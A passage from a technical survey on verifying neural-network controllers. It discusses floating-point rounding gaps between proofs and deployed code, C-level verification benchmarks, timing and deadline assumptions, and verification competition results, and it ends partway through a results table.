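Some designs avoid computing $R$ in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calls architectures that move certification to run time "proofs on demand". For example, before each command, the software can look for a plan that would bring the system from the states the command would lead to back to a safe one. If it finds such a plan, it stores the plan and lets the command through. If not, it follows the last plan it stored.

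Because the software checks every plan, the planner doesn't have to be trustworthy. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mentions versions of Simplex that treat both controllers as black boxes, so even the backup could be a network. But each plan must end in a state where the system can remain safe, and the software has to find and check such a plan before the next command is due.

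## Whether a proof holds for the software that runs

A proof made in advance usually describes a function over the real numbers, but the device runs compiled code that rounds almost every result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists Marabou, CORA and NNV among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues write that most publications assume the guarantee carries over to the running code. A run-time monitor instead checks the commands the software actually issues, whatever arithmetic produced them.

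This implementation gap matters most for properties of the network alone, because the proof covers nothing else. It also affects closed-loop proofs and derived properties, which rely on bounds for the network's output, to a degree that depends on how much margin they leave. In Mandal and colleagues' docking proof, the certificate has to fall by at least $10^{-7}$ per step. This is about the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so a small rounding error in a thrust command could cancel the guaranteed decrease. Conformance tests and simulated scenarios run the real network, so they include its rounding if the vehicle uses the same code and hardware. With a run-time monitor, the monitor's own code has to be correct.

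### Where the difference comes from

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits. Whole numbers are exact up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. The next one has no representation and rounds back down, so the order of a sum can change its result:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 &= 0\\
(16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 &= 1
\end{aligned}
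$$

In real arithmetic, both lines equal 1. A neuron adds up dozens or hundreds of products, and an ONNX file does not fix the order. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that can change it or the rounding, and Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe the compiler's part:

| Cause | What changes |
|---|---|
| Parallel hardware | A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time |
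| Automatic choice of algorithm | The software library picks one of several ways to compute a convolution, such as plain loops or a Fourier transform |
| Layer fusion | The library merges neighbouring layers to save time, which changes the calculation |
| Compiler | It may keep a result in a wider register, or round once instead of twice for a multiplication and an addition |
| Mathematical library | Functions such as exp and tanh are approximations that differ between libraries |

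Even when the order of operations is fixed, rounding can break a property. The function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 at $x = 15$ and 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$, because adding 1 rounds the denominator up. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use this as an example of a monotonicity property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails in the program.

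Besides the order of operations, conversion and quantisation can make the network that runs differ from the one that was verified. Engineers often convert a network to ONNX by re-implementing it by hand, and nobody verifies the conversion. They may also quantise the network, replacing its numbers with small integers to save memory and power. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If these represent distances from 0 to 200 m, neighbouring values are about 0.8 m apart, so rounding to them causes far larger errors than 32-bit rounding does.

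### How much damage rounding does

Murray credits Kai Jia and Martin Rinard with showing in 2021 that a verifier can certify an input as robust even though the running network classifies a nearby input differently. They looked for inputs almost exactly at the permitted distance from the point where the label changes, so that a tiny error was enough to make the certificate wrong. A reported violation may also fail to occur in the running software. Manino and colleagues translated 208 benchmark problems with known violations into C and reran the violating inputs. For two problems, none of those inputs still violated the property.

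Cordeiro and colleagues also cite two measurements of accuracy. One study found a 2.9% difference after repeating the same training run on different platforms, but that figure includes differences that arise during training. Another found a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline, which includes camera noise and image processing. A verified network has finished training, so the relevant measurement would be how often its answers change when it moves from one platform to another, and neither study isolates that.

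Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can bound the exact result correctly and still miss values that the device produces. If the device always adds in one known order, a verifier can avoid this by computing its bounds in the same order and precision. If the order varies, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and Szász et al. suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

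They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the platform. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% in the other. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same GPU when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier configurations they tried missed the behaviour that depended on precision. Such a network has to be built on purpose, so this result should worry a manufacturer that buys a network more than one that trains its own.

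Murray found a less serious problem in ordinary networks. The experiments tested a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. For each of three image classifiers, a search found 30 false certificates, all for image changes of at most about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, another search found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then altered the digit classifier's parameters to amplify its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. The certifier had no way to establish that rounding was harmless in the original networks.

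### Checking the network as a C program

Software verifiers can avoid the gap by analysing the program itself. ESBMC and CBMC look for an input that leads a C program to a forbidden line. Hsieh and colleagues used CBMC in this way for their lane-keeping controller, with a contract in place of the network. To include a network, an engineer first turns it into C with a converter such as onnx2c, then adds a short main function that states the property. For the crosswind car, it could look like this:

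```c
int main() {
  float x[2], y[1];
  x[0] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  x[1] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x[0] >= -3.25f && x[0] <= 3.25f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(x[1] >= -3.25f && x[1] <= 3.25f);
  steer(x, y);
  double e = (double)y[0] + 2.0 * x[0] - x[1];
  if (!(e > -1.25 && e < 1.25)) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The "nondet" calls stand for any 32-bit number, and the "assume" lines discard values outside the precondition. If `steer` contains both the network and the code that rescales the readings, the proof also covers the embedding.

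Both tools unroll loops, writing out the loop body once for each iteration, and translate the result into a logical formula. A network's loops have fixed lengths, so unrolling can cover every iteration, but the resulting formulas are enormous. One layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs needs 4,096 multiplications, and the solver has to reason about the individual bits of each.

At this level, the ordinary faults of C programs matter again. A loop may read past the end of an array. A sum may overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", for which every comparison is false. The last check in the example starts with "not" to catch this case too. 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so even 127 + 1 can overflow. Proofs over the real numbers cover none of these faults. Calls to exp or tanh pose a different problem, because the C standard leaves their exact results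 to each library.

Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, published a first benchmark for this kind of verification, with 32 networks and 607 properties. Its 2025 successor has 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. These four gave the most correct answers:

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong | No answer |
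|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |

For anyone who needs a proof, the "safe" column matters most. The best tool proved 76 of the 450 safe programs safe. CBMC's 305 correct "unsafe" answers are less impressive than they look, because a tool that always answered "unsafe" would be right 462 times. PeSCo's ten errors are the most dangerous in the table because it declared unsafe programs safe.

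Most of the successes involve single functions or layers. On one family of networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, ten of them with layers of only four neurons. The benchmark also has 296 properties of controllers for tasks such as spacecraft docking. Only CBMC solved any of these, with 80 correct answers.

Part of the problem is the mathematical library. When Manino and colleagues gave the tools the source code of functions such as exp, CBMC's wrong answers on the affected programs almost disappeared, and the number of correct ones changed little. ESBMC did slightly worse, probably because it had more code to analyse.

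Progress has been uneven. Manino and colleagues, who also develop ESBMC, ran its yearly versions on the new benchmark. The first benchmark had exposed a bug that led to 295 wrong answers, and the 2024 version reduced that number to zero. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers in 2024, 231 correct and ten wrong in 2025, and 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

### Leaving room for rounding

An engineer can also keep the real-valued proof and tighten the property. Suppose the running code's output is always within $\eta$ of the exact network's. If a solver proves the crosswind property with $1.25 - \eta$ in place of 1.25, the running code satisfies the original property, and the rounding error is counted in the car's error budget.

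The textbook bound for a neuron that adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic is approximately

$$n \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot \sum_i |w_i x_i|$$

The bound holds for every order of addition, as long as no value becomes too large or too small for the format. With 20 inputs and products whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0001. Later layers can amplify it, so a tool has to carry the bound through the whole network, but a tolerance of 1.25 m leaves plenty of room for the error. The formula also accounts for the altered networks, which produce huge intermediate values that cancel out. Because it adds the sizes of those values, the bound is huge as well, and the proof correctly fails.

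Murray's new certifier applies this idea to classifiers. The older check requires the winning label's score to lead every other score by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. The new one requires a lead of more than $L\varepsilon + E$, where $E$ bounds the rounding error for every image within distance $\varepsilon$. The cost is the fall in the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier approves:

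| Test images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% |

Measuring the errors against a 64-bit run of the same network raises the last figure to 27.5%. The method certifies nothing for networks that run in 16 bits, where rounding is much coarser. The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but it does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific code, and the certifier is an unverified Python program.

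A control system can have a built-in margin for error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller that tolerates a bounded error in its commands and trains a network to imitate it. If the network's error stays within the bound along the system's path, the system keeps the original controller's safety and stability guarantees. The margin is used for imitation error, but any unused part could absorb rounding error.

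Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the research centre ONERA, apply a similar rule to test results. If a requirement allows an error of 5 m and the trained network's largest error on the test set is 4.2 m, the code on the aircraft may differ from the trained network by up to 0.8 m. They define four levels of agreement between code and model, from following the same mathematical formula to matching bit for bit. Higher levels need less margin but take more work to reach. The method is meant to fit ED-324, a draft aviation standard that so far covers only the less critical kinds of failure. The method's guarantee covers only the inputs in the test set, whereas Murray's bound covers every input in a region.

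### Making the calculation exact or repeatable

Quantisation can help verification, even though it makes a network less precise, because the order of addition doesn't change an integer sum unless a value exceeds its range. Solvers for bit-level formulas or integer programming can represent a quantised network exactly. But the quantised network is a different function from the original, so an engineer has to prove the property again.

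When there are few possible inputs, a computer can try them all. Manino and colleagues established the right answers for functions of one variable by running all $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion. Two 32-bit inputs would require $2^{64}$ runs. Bak and Tran's grid for ACAS Xu avoids this because each cell needs only one run. If an aircraft had that grid built in, running the networks with the aircraft's own code and processor would automatically include their rounding errors in the analysis, provided the code always gives the same output for the same input.

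A small controller compiled for a single processor core usually produces identical results each time it runs on the same input. Large perception networks on GPUs often don't, and *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries which force identical results across GPUs are considerably slower and take considerable engineering effort.

### Verified code and checked proofs

Code generated from a proof would remove the need to trust a converter. The obstacle is the size of ONNX, which defines 193 operators, many of them only loosely, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) had already reported a working group on a stricter ONNX profile for aeronautics. The current group, SONNX, includes Airbus, Thales and ONERA. Jenn writes in *SONNX* that the group aims to meet safety-critical requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard.

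An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, shows how this could work. It gives each operator in a small subset a mathematical definition and a step-by-step implementation, with a proof that the two agree. A tool then extracts C code from the implementation. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* suggests using such code as a reference for testing faster versions. The proof does not cover the C compiler, although CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, has existed for years. Roy and colleagues leave the meaning of number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 to ONNX, so a precise definition of ONNX would also let a query about 32-bit numbers refer to the rounded values that the device computes.

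The verifier may also have bugs, and independent proof checking guards against them. Marabou's built-in checker offers limited protection because it also calculates in floating point. *TorchLean* (2026) instead uses a small checker written in the proof assistant Lean. A Python script exports the network and the property, and the checker computes bounds on the outputs and returns "safe" or "unknown". People still have to trust the export step, and a checked proof applies only to the arithmetic it assumes.

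### A proof from the plant to the machine code

The network is only part of the program. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) examined 62 controllers built in Simulink, a common design tool. The structure that organises a controller into subsystems made up 68 to 72% of it, and the core control logic was only a small part. Blocks that limit signals, such as a cap on a motor's current, had largely disappeared from the controllers with learned components. Without such a block, a wildly wrong output can go straight to the physical system being controlled.

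An end-to-end proof for one deployed device would show whether these methods fit together. The vancomycin doser is a good candidate because Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the drug's concentration, Murray's theory of rounding and CompCert's proof all exist in Rocq. The missing parts include a proof that the C code implements the network, a rounding margin in the dose limit, and an independent check of Marabou's result.

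Such a project would be most useful if it reported the hours of expert work, the solver time, the loss of speed, and how much has to be redone after retraining. The amount of expert work needed may be falling. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems. Speed also matters for safety, because a controller whose arithmetic is correct can still send its command too late.

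## Timing: control periods, delays and deadlines

Closed-loop proofs usually assume that the software reads the sensors at exact intervals and that each command takes effect at the moment of the reading. On real computers, the intervals vary and the network takes time to compute each command. A safety property of a moving system therefore always includes a timing model, even if it is unstated, and the property can hold under one timing model and fail under another.

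### A pendulum that is safe only with sampling

In one of the competition's problems, a network applies torque to an upside-down pendulum. The pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 rad (57° to 67°) from upright and may be falling further at up to 0.2 rad/s. From 0.5 s to 1 s after the start, its angle must be between 0 and 1 rad. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that sets the torque every 0.05 s and holds it in between. The fourth tool, immrax, does not support this sample-and-hold control, so its developers assumed a network that reacts continuously. Under that assumption, the property fails because a pendulum that starts at the greatest angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after 0.5 s.

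None of the tools made a mistake, since they analysed different systems. But the direction of the disagreement is surprising, because one would expect a controller that reacts at every instant to do at least as well as one that reacts 20 times a second. Sasaki and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, but a simpler system shows how it can happen. Its state is a single number $x$ that changes at the rate $u$, and its controller sets $u = -2x$. The system starts at $x = 1$, and $|x|$ must be at most 0.36 from 0.5 s to 1 s.

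| Control period | $x$ at 0.5 s | Requirement | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.368 | Violated | Approaches 0 |
| 0.01 s | 0.364 | Violated | Approaches 0 |
| 0.05 s | 0.349 | Met | Approaches 0 |
| 0.5 s | 0 | Met | Stays at 0 |
| 1 s | 0 | Violated | Swings between 1 and −1 forever |
| 1.5 s | 0 | Violated | Swings more and more widely |

A sampled controller holds a command that it computed for an earlier, larger $x$, so it pushes harder than continuous feedback, which weakens the command as $x$ shrinks. The harder push helps until the control period is so long that the system overshoots.

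A proof for one period therefore doesn't cover longer or shorter ones. If an engineer fitted a faster computer and ran this controller every 0.01 s instead of every 0.05 s, the system would start to violate its requirement. The specification should state the control period along with the starting ranges.

### Periods, delays and jitter

The control period is only one of several quantities that a timing model has to fix:

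| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Control period | Time from one sensor reading to the next |
| Sensing-to-action delay | Time from a reading until the command based on it takes effect |
| Jitter | Variation in the period or the delay from one round to the next |
| Worst-case execution time | Longest time the program can take on a given processor, for any input |
| Missed deadline | A round in which the program has not finished when its command is due |

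A delay can make a controller fail even when its period is suitable. With a period of 0.5 s, the controller in the example brings $x$ to exactly zero and keeps it there. But if each command takes effect one period late, and $u$ is zero until the first one arrives, successive readings of $x$ are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and this cycle repeats forever. Random delays and lost messages can also destabilise a controller designed for ideal latency, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026).

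In the cruise-control problem, the control period is 0.1 s and the delay is zero. If the computer instead needs 0.1 s to compute each command, an ego car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. If the lead car starts to brake just after a reading, up to 0.1 s passes before the next reading and another 0.1 s before the ego car responds, so the ego car can travel up to 6 m before responding. If both cars brake to a stop, the computing time reduces the final gap by 3 m, however hard they brake.

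Within the competition's five seconds, the loss is smaller. If the ego car copies the lead car's command of −2 m/s², responding 100 ms late reduces the gap by about 0.9 m, and the ego car's slightly higher speed raises the required gap by 0.3 m. The total of about 1.2 m is small compared with the margin of almost 15 m that remains even if the ego car doesn't respond at all. The competition's result would probably still hold with such a delay, but the safety property might fail in an emergency stop.

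### Finding the worst-case execution time

To limit the delay, an engineer needs the worst-case execution time. Running the program many times and taking the slowest run doesn't establish it, because some untested input could take longer. Static timing analysis examines the compiled program instead:

1. Turn the machine code into a graph of all the paths that execution can take.
2. Find the greatest possible number of passes through each loop.
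3. Use a model of the processor to bound the number of cycles for each block of instructions.
4. Find the path with the greatest total, and divide by the clock rate.

According to *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024), this can find the true worst case, but it isn't always feasible for complex programs.

Plain feed-forward networks suit the analysis very well. A fully connected layer performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, and its loops have fixed lengths. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, built a tool called Keras2C that turns a trained network into simple C code. They compiled the code for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. Their main example is a network with 24,320 connections that steers a model racing car. It must produce a command every 100 ms,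 during which the car travels 24 cm at top speed. For a single 50 MHz core, the analysis proved these bounds:

| Network | Fixed-point arithmetic | Floating-point arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Racing-car controller | 83 ms | 3,235 ms |
| LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 752 ms | 30,381 ms |

The racing car is guaranteed to meet its deadline only if its network uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Pearce and colleagues explain that floating-point operations take an unpredictable amount of time, which makes the timing analysis inaccurate. Switching to fixed-point arithmetic changes the network, as quantisation does, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply.

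The bound for the racing car is about 170 cycles per connection. At that rate, the cruise-control network, with roughly 1,700 connections, would need about 6 ms on the same slow processor. Assuming no delay introduces only a small error for a controller of this size.

Software that is fast on average can be slow in the worst case. Pearce and colleagues ran the racing-car network a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, using their own code and TensorFlow Lite, a library for small devices. TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average (0.096 ms against 0.98 ms), but its slowest run took 2.3 ms, against 1.4 ms for Keras2C. On a network with only nine connections, TensorFlow Lite's slowest run took 15 ms, more than 500 times its average.

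### Hardware and networks that resist the analysis

Most processors are harder to model than Patmos, and *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) lists compiler optimisations, instruction pipelines and memory caches among the reasons. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, so the same instruction can be fast or slow depending on what ran before it. If the analysis cannot determine which, it has to assume the slow case.

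Cores that share memory also slow one another down. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) adapts a generator of certifiable aircraft code to processors with several cores. For an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, using four cores lowered the static bound on execution time by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because the schedule does not divide the two largest layers between the cores. At a billion cycles per second, the four-core bound is still almost 27 s.

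That bound accounts for interference between cores only through a safety margin. On a real four-core chip, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues found that loading the input took more than three times as many cycles when all four cores did it at once. Another layer took about twice its usual time in one run out of ten, even on a single core. A limit based only on the other nine runs would have been far too low for that layer.

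Graphics processors are fast enough for large networks, but Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025), in *MultiVic*, consider them unpredictable because of how they execute programs and share memory. In their processor design, each core has a private memory, and a separate core moves data between these memories on a schedule that the compiler fixes in advance. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) explains how to use such a schedule to combine the time bounds for separate subtasks and data transfers into a bound for the whole network.

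Execution time hardly varied across 100 runs of a matrix multiplication on a prototype of MultiVic on a reconfigurable chip. But multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices took about 4.3 s on the best configuration, and the study did not run a complete neural network.

The fixed schedule also requires a data flow that does not depend on the input. This is a problem for networks with early exits, which stop after a few layers if their confidence score is already high. A worst-case bound has to assume that the network never stops early, so early exits lower the average time but not the bound. Language models are an even harder case because they produce an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the number of tokens is not known in advance.

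### Building delay into the design and the proof

Synchronous programming languages such as Esterel divide a program's execution into ticks. The programmer treats the computation within a tick as instantaneous, and a separate analysis checks that the longest tick fits into the time available. Roop, Pearce and Monadjem applied this idea to neural networks in 2018. According to Pearce and colleagues, the method produced predictable code only for fully connected networks, and formal timing bounds were published for only two, with 9 and 15 connections. Keras2C, which does not use Esterel, lowered those bounds from 0.82 and 0.49 ms to 0.1 ms each.

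Time-triggered execution removes jitter by fixing in advance when each step happens. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe one form of this, logical execution time, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. The software holds each command until the start of the next period, even if the network finishes early. The delay is then exactly one period, as long as the worst-case execution time fits inside it. In the cruise-control problem, this would mean accepting a delay of 100 ms in order to know it exactly. If the network needs only 6 ms, an engineer could make the delay much shorter by shortening the period, but would have to prove the property again.

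A proof can include a constant delay $D$ by treating the previous command as part of the state. For the simple system above, with period $T$, the next state is

$$x' = x + D\,u_{previous} + (T - D)\,u$$

The old command acts for the first $D$ seconds of the period, and the new one for the rest. A reachability tool has to track one more variable but otherwise works as before.

If the delay varies, an engineer can treat it as a sensor error instead. Suppose the crosswind car moves sideways at up to 1 m/s and its readings are up to 0.1 s old. The delay can then add up to 0.1 m to the sensor error, which raises the maximum from 0.25 to 0.35 m. Sensor error enters the car's budget three times, so the network's allowance falls from 1.25 to 0.95 m. The proof then covers any sequence of reading delays up to 0.1 s, but a slow steering motor would need its own allowance.

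Some proofs also cover irregular timing and slow human reactions. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) certifies linear controllers for every sequence of sampling times within a chosen limit. For neural controllers, *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) proves stability when a trigger uses the system's state to choose the next sampling time. This is easier than tolerating missed deadlines, because a deadline can be missed at the worst possible moment. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) includes a collision-avoidance proof that allows for delayed human reactions.

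### Missed deadlines

Xu and colleagues argue that designing for the worst-case execution time is often too pessimistic, because the slowest runs are extremely rare. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (2024) points out that the industrial and automotive safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow a very small probability of failure, so a system may tolerate occasional misses. An engineer could avoid misses by choosing a longer period, but *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) warns that this may worsen control the rest of the time.

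If the computer can miss a deadline, the specification has to define what happens next. The computer may abort the late calculation, or let it finish and skip the next one. The actuator may hold its last command or switch to zero. Suppose a car is braking for an obstacle at 30 m/s when its computer misses one deadline. The car keeps braking if the actuator holds its last command, but switching to zero makes it coast for 0.1 s and stop 3 m further on. At 5 m/s, the same miss would add only 0.5 m. If the car were accelerating instead, switching to zero would be safer.

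Limiting the average number of missed deadlines is not enough, because the misses can be consecutive. If 1% of deadlines may be missed over 1,000 rounds, all ten misses can come in a row, and a car at 30 m/s then travels 30 m without a new command. A weakly-hard constraint instead limits the misses in every window of a given length, for example to two in any 300 consecutive rounds.

Checking every pattern that this constraint permits requires a state machine with about 45,000 states, roughly one for each way of placing two misses among 300 rounds. de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026), in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, replace it with a smaller machine that accepts all the permitted patterns and some others, so a safety proof for the smaller machine covers every permitted pattern. They used it to verify systems for which existing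 tools return no result. Xu, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) instead start from the largest acceptable deviation from the ideal path, derive how many deadlines the controller must meet in each window, and then build a schedule that satisfies this requirement.

Even brute force looks feasible for a small neural controller. The cruise-control problem has 50 rounds, so there are 1,276 patterns with at most two missed deadlines. JuliaReach proved the original property in half a second, so checking every pattern would take about ten minutes if each took as long.

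### Robot models that are slower than the control loop

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, often take longer than one control step to compute an action. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports measured times of 150 ms for the model π0.5 and 206 ms for SmolVLA, with control steps of 50 ms. As *FASTER* (2026) explains, a robot can switch to new actions only at the start of a control step, so the delay rounds up to a whole number of steps. That makes it three steps for π0.5 and five for SmolVLA.

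To keep the robot moving in the meantime, these models output a sequence of future actions. The robot then carries out actions in a later interval than the one the model predicted them for. *VLASH* (2025) tries to correct this mismatch by estimating where the robot will be when the actions start. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four remedies at delays of up to 20 control steps. Of the training-based remedies, training the model with simulated delays was the most robust, and it adds no computation at run time. However, *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that existing methods, including this kind of training, do substantially worse at high latency.

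These experiments measure how well robots perform tasks and don't bound the delay. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) shows where a bound would matter. The robot always has enough committed actions to cover the wait for the model, provided that the wait never exceeds the planned time. The model's measured time of 80 ms on a graphics card doesn't guarantee that the wait will stay within that limit.

Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, does not need a bound on how long the language model takes. In his simulations, a robot drives through corridors while a language model interprets a sign or a delivery request. On the robot's computer, this took 26 to 93 s on average, depending on the task and the load. Meanwhile, the software calculates the last moment at which the robot can start braking without coming too close to a wall or to pedestrians' predicted paths.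 The robot brakes at that moment unless a new plan has already passed the same check.

In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while moving. But the simulated pedestrians never step aside, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main experiment and in 32% of 600 further missions with the language model running live. The safety check applies only while the robot is moving, so these contacts do not violate it. This may be acceptable for some machines, but a car stopped on a motorway would need a different property.

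Reasoning less shortens the wait but makes the language model's answers worse. Without reasoning, the model sent the robot into a closed corridor in 25% of the sign missions, compared with 1% with full reasoning. When the computer was also processing camera images, full reasoning made too many missions late, and the only tested policy that met all of Iqbal's targets for signs had a limit of 256 tokens.

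### Time in each kind of specification

A property of the network alone does not constrain timing. An ACAS Xu network can satisfy Property 3 whether it takes a millisecond or a minute to produce its advice. Closed-loop properties account for at least the control period, because the system model includes it. The envelopes in differential dynamic logic also cover jitter in the period, because they let the controller run at any interval up to $T$. But they assume that each command takes effect immediately, unless the plant model includes the delay.

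Temporal logic can put a deadline on the behaviour itself, but such formulas are easy to get wrong. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2022) includes an example rule about stop signs. The formula allows a car 0.3 s to stop after it recognises a sign, but the English version says that a moving car must not have recognised a sign in the last 0.3 s, which leaves it no time to stop. Even the formula's deadline is hard to meet, since a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within 0.3 s only from 2.4 m/s or less.

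Contracts are well suited to specifying timing requirements, since one team often builds the network and another the computer it runs on. Zheng and colleagues list latency bounds among the assumptions a contract can state and response times among the properties it can require. Such a contract helps only if someone can establish the latency bound, which is realistic for a small controller on a simple processor but much harder for a large model on a graphics card.

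A run-time guard such as Simplex can tolerate a slow neural network by treating late commands as unsafe. But the guard itself must respond quickly, because any delay increases the safety margin at which the backup has to take over.

The competition could show how much these timing assumptions matter. Sasaki and colleagues are considering a common file format that would specify each problem's control period. If the format also included the delay, the jitter and what happens after a missed deadline, each tool could report the largest delay for which it still proves the property. An engineer could compare that delay with the worst-case execution time on the real processor. Checking this comparison would require running the controller on that processor in a physical system and delaying its commands, first up to the proved limit and then beyond it.

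## How the form of a property affects what can be proved

Larger networks are usually harder to verify. A property is also harder to prove if it lets many inputs vary, covers many control periods, or sets a limit close to the system's actual behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from two yearly competitions, VNN-COMP for networks in isolation and ARCH-COMP for closed-loop systems.

### The worst case

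Katz and colleagues' proof that network verification is NP-complete builds logic out of ReLUs. The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only if $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. In that case $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ is 1, and in every other case it is 0. A network with two outputs can therefore encode the whole list:

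$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\ldots)\\
y_2 &= \sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

If the inputs are 0 or 1, then $y_1 = 1$ exactly when every clause holds. For inputs between 0 and 1, the second output, $y_2$, is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that looks for an input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ is therefore solving the 3-SAT problem, for which there is no known polynomial-time algorithm.

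VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind, which encode formulas with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the answers in advance, so the networks also help to find bugs in verifiers. But people don't train networks like these for tasks such as steering a car, so the worst case is weak evidence of how hard it is to verify the networks they do train.

### Branch-and-bound

The leading tools use branch-and-bound to avoid checking all $2^k$ ReLU cases. They compute bounds on the output over the whole input region and stop if the bounds satisfy the property. Otherwise they split the region, or split one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and compute new bounds for each part.

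For example, consider the claim that the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs at most 1.5 for $x$ from −1 to 1. Each ReLU is at most 1, so adding their separate bounds gives 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. If the input range is split at zero, one of the two ReLUs is always 0 in each half. The bound then drops to 1 in both halves, which proves the claim.

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Several tools compute bounds with CROWN, which works backwards from the output and so takes later layers into account. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that CROWN's bounds are often much tighter than those from a forward pass, with a moderate increase in computation.

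The amount of splitting also depends on how many ReLUs the initial bounds leave undecided. Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs are undecided. The rewritten networks compute the same function, so the same properties hold, but they are harder to prove.

### Networks in isolation

In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. These are some of the results:

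| Tool | Problems solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
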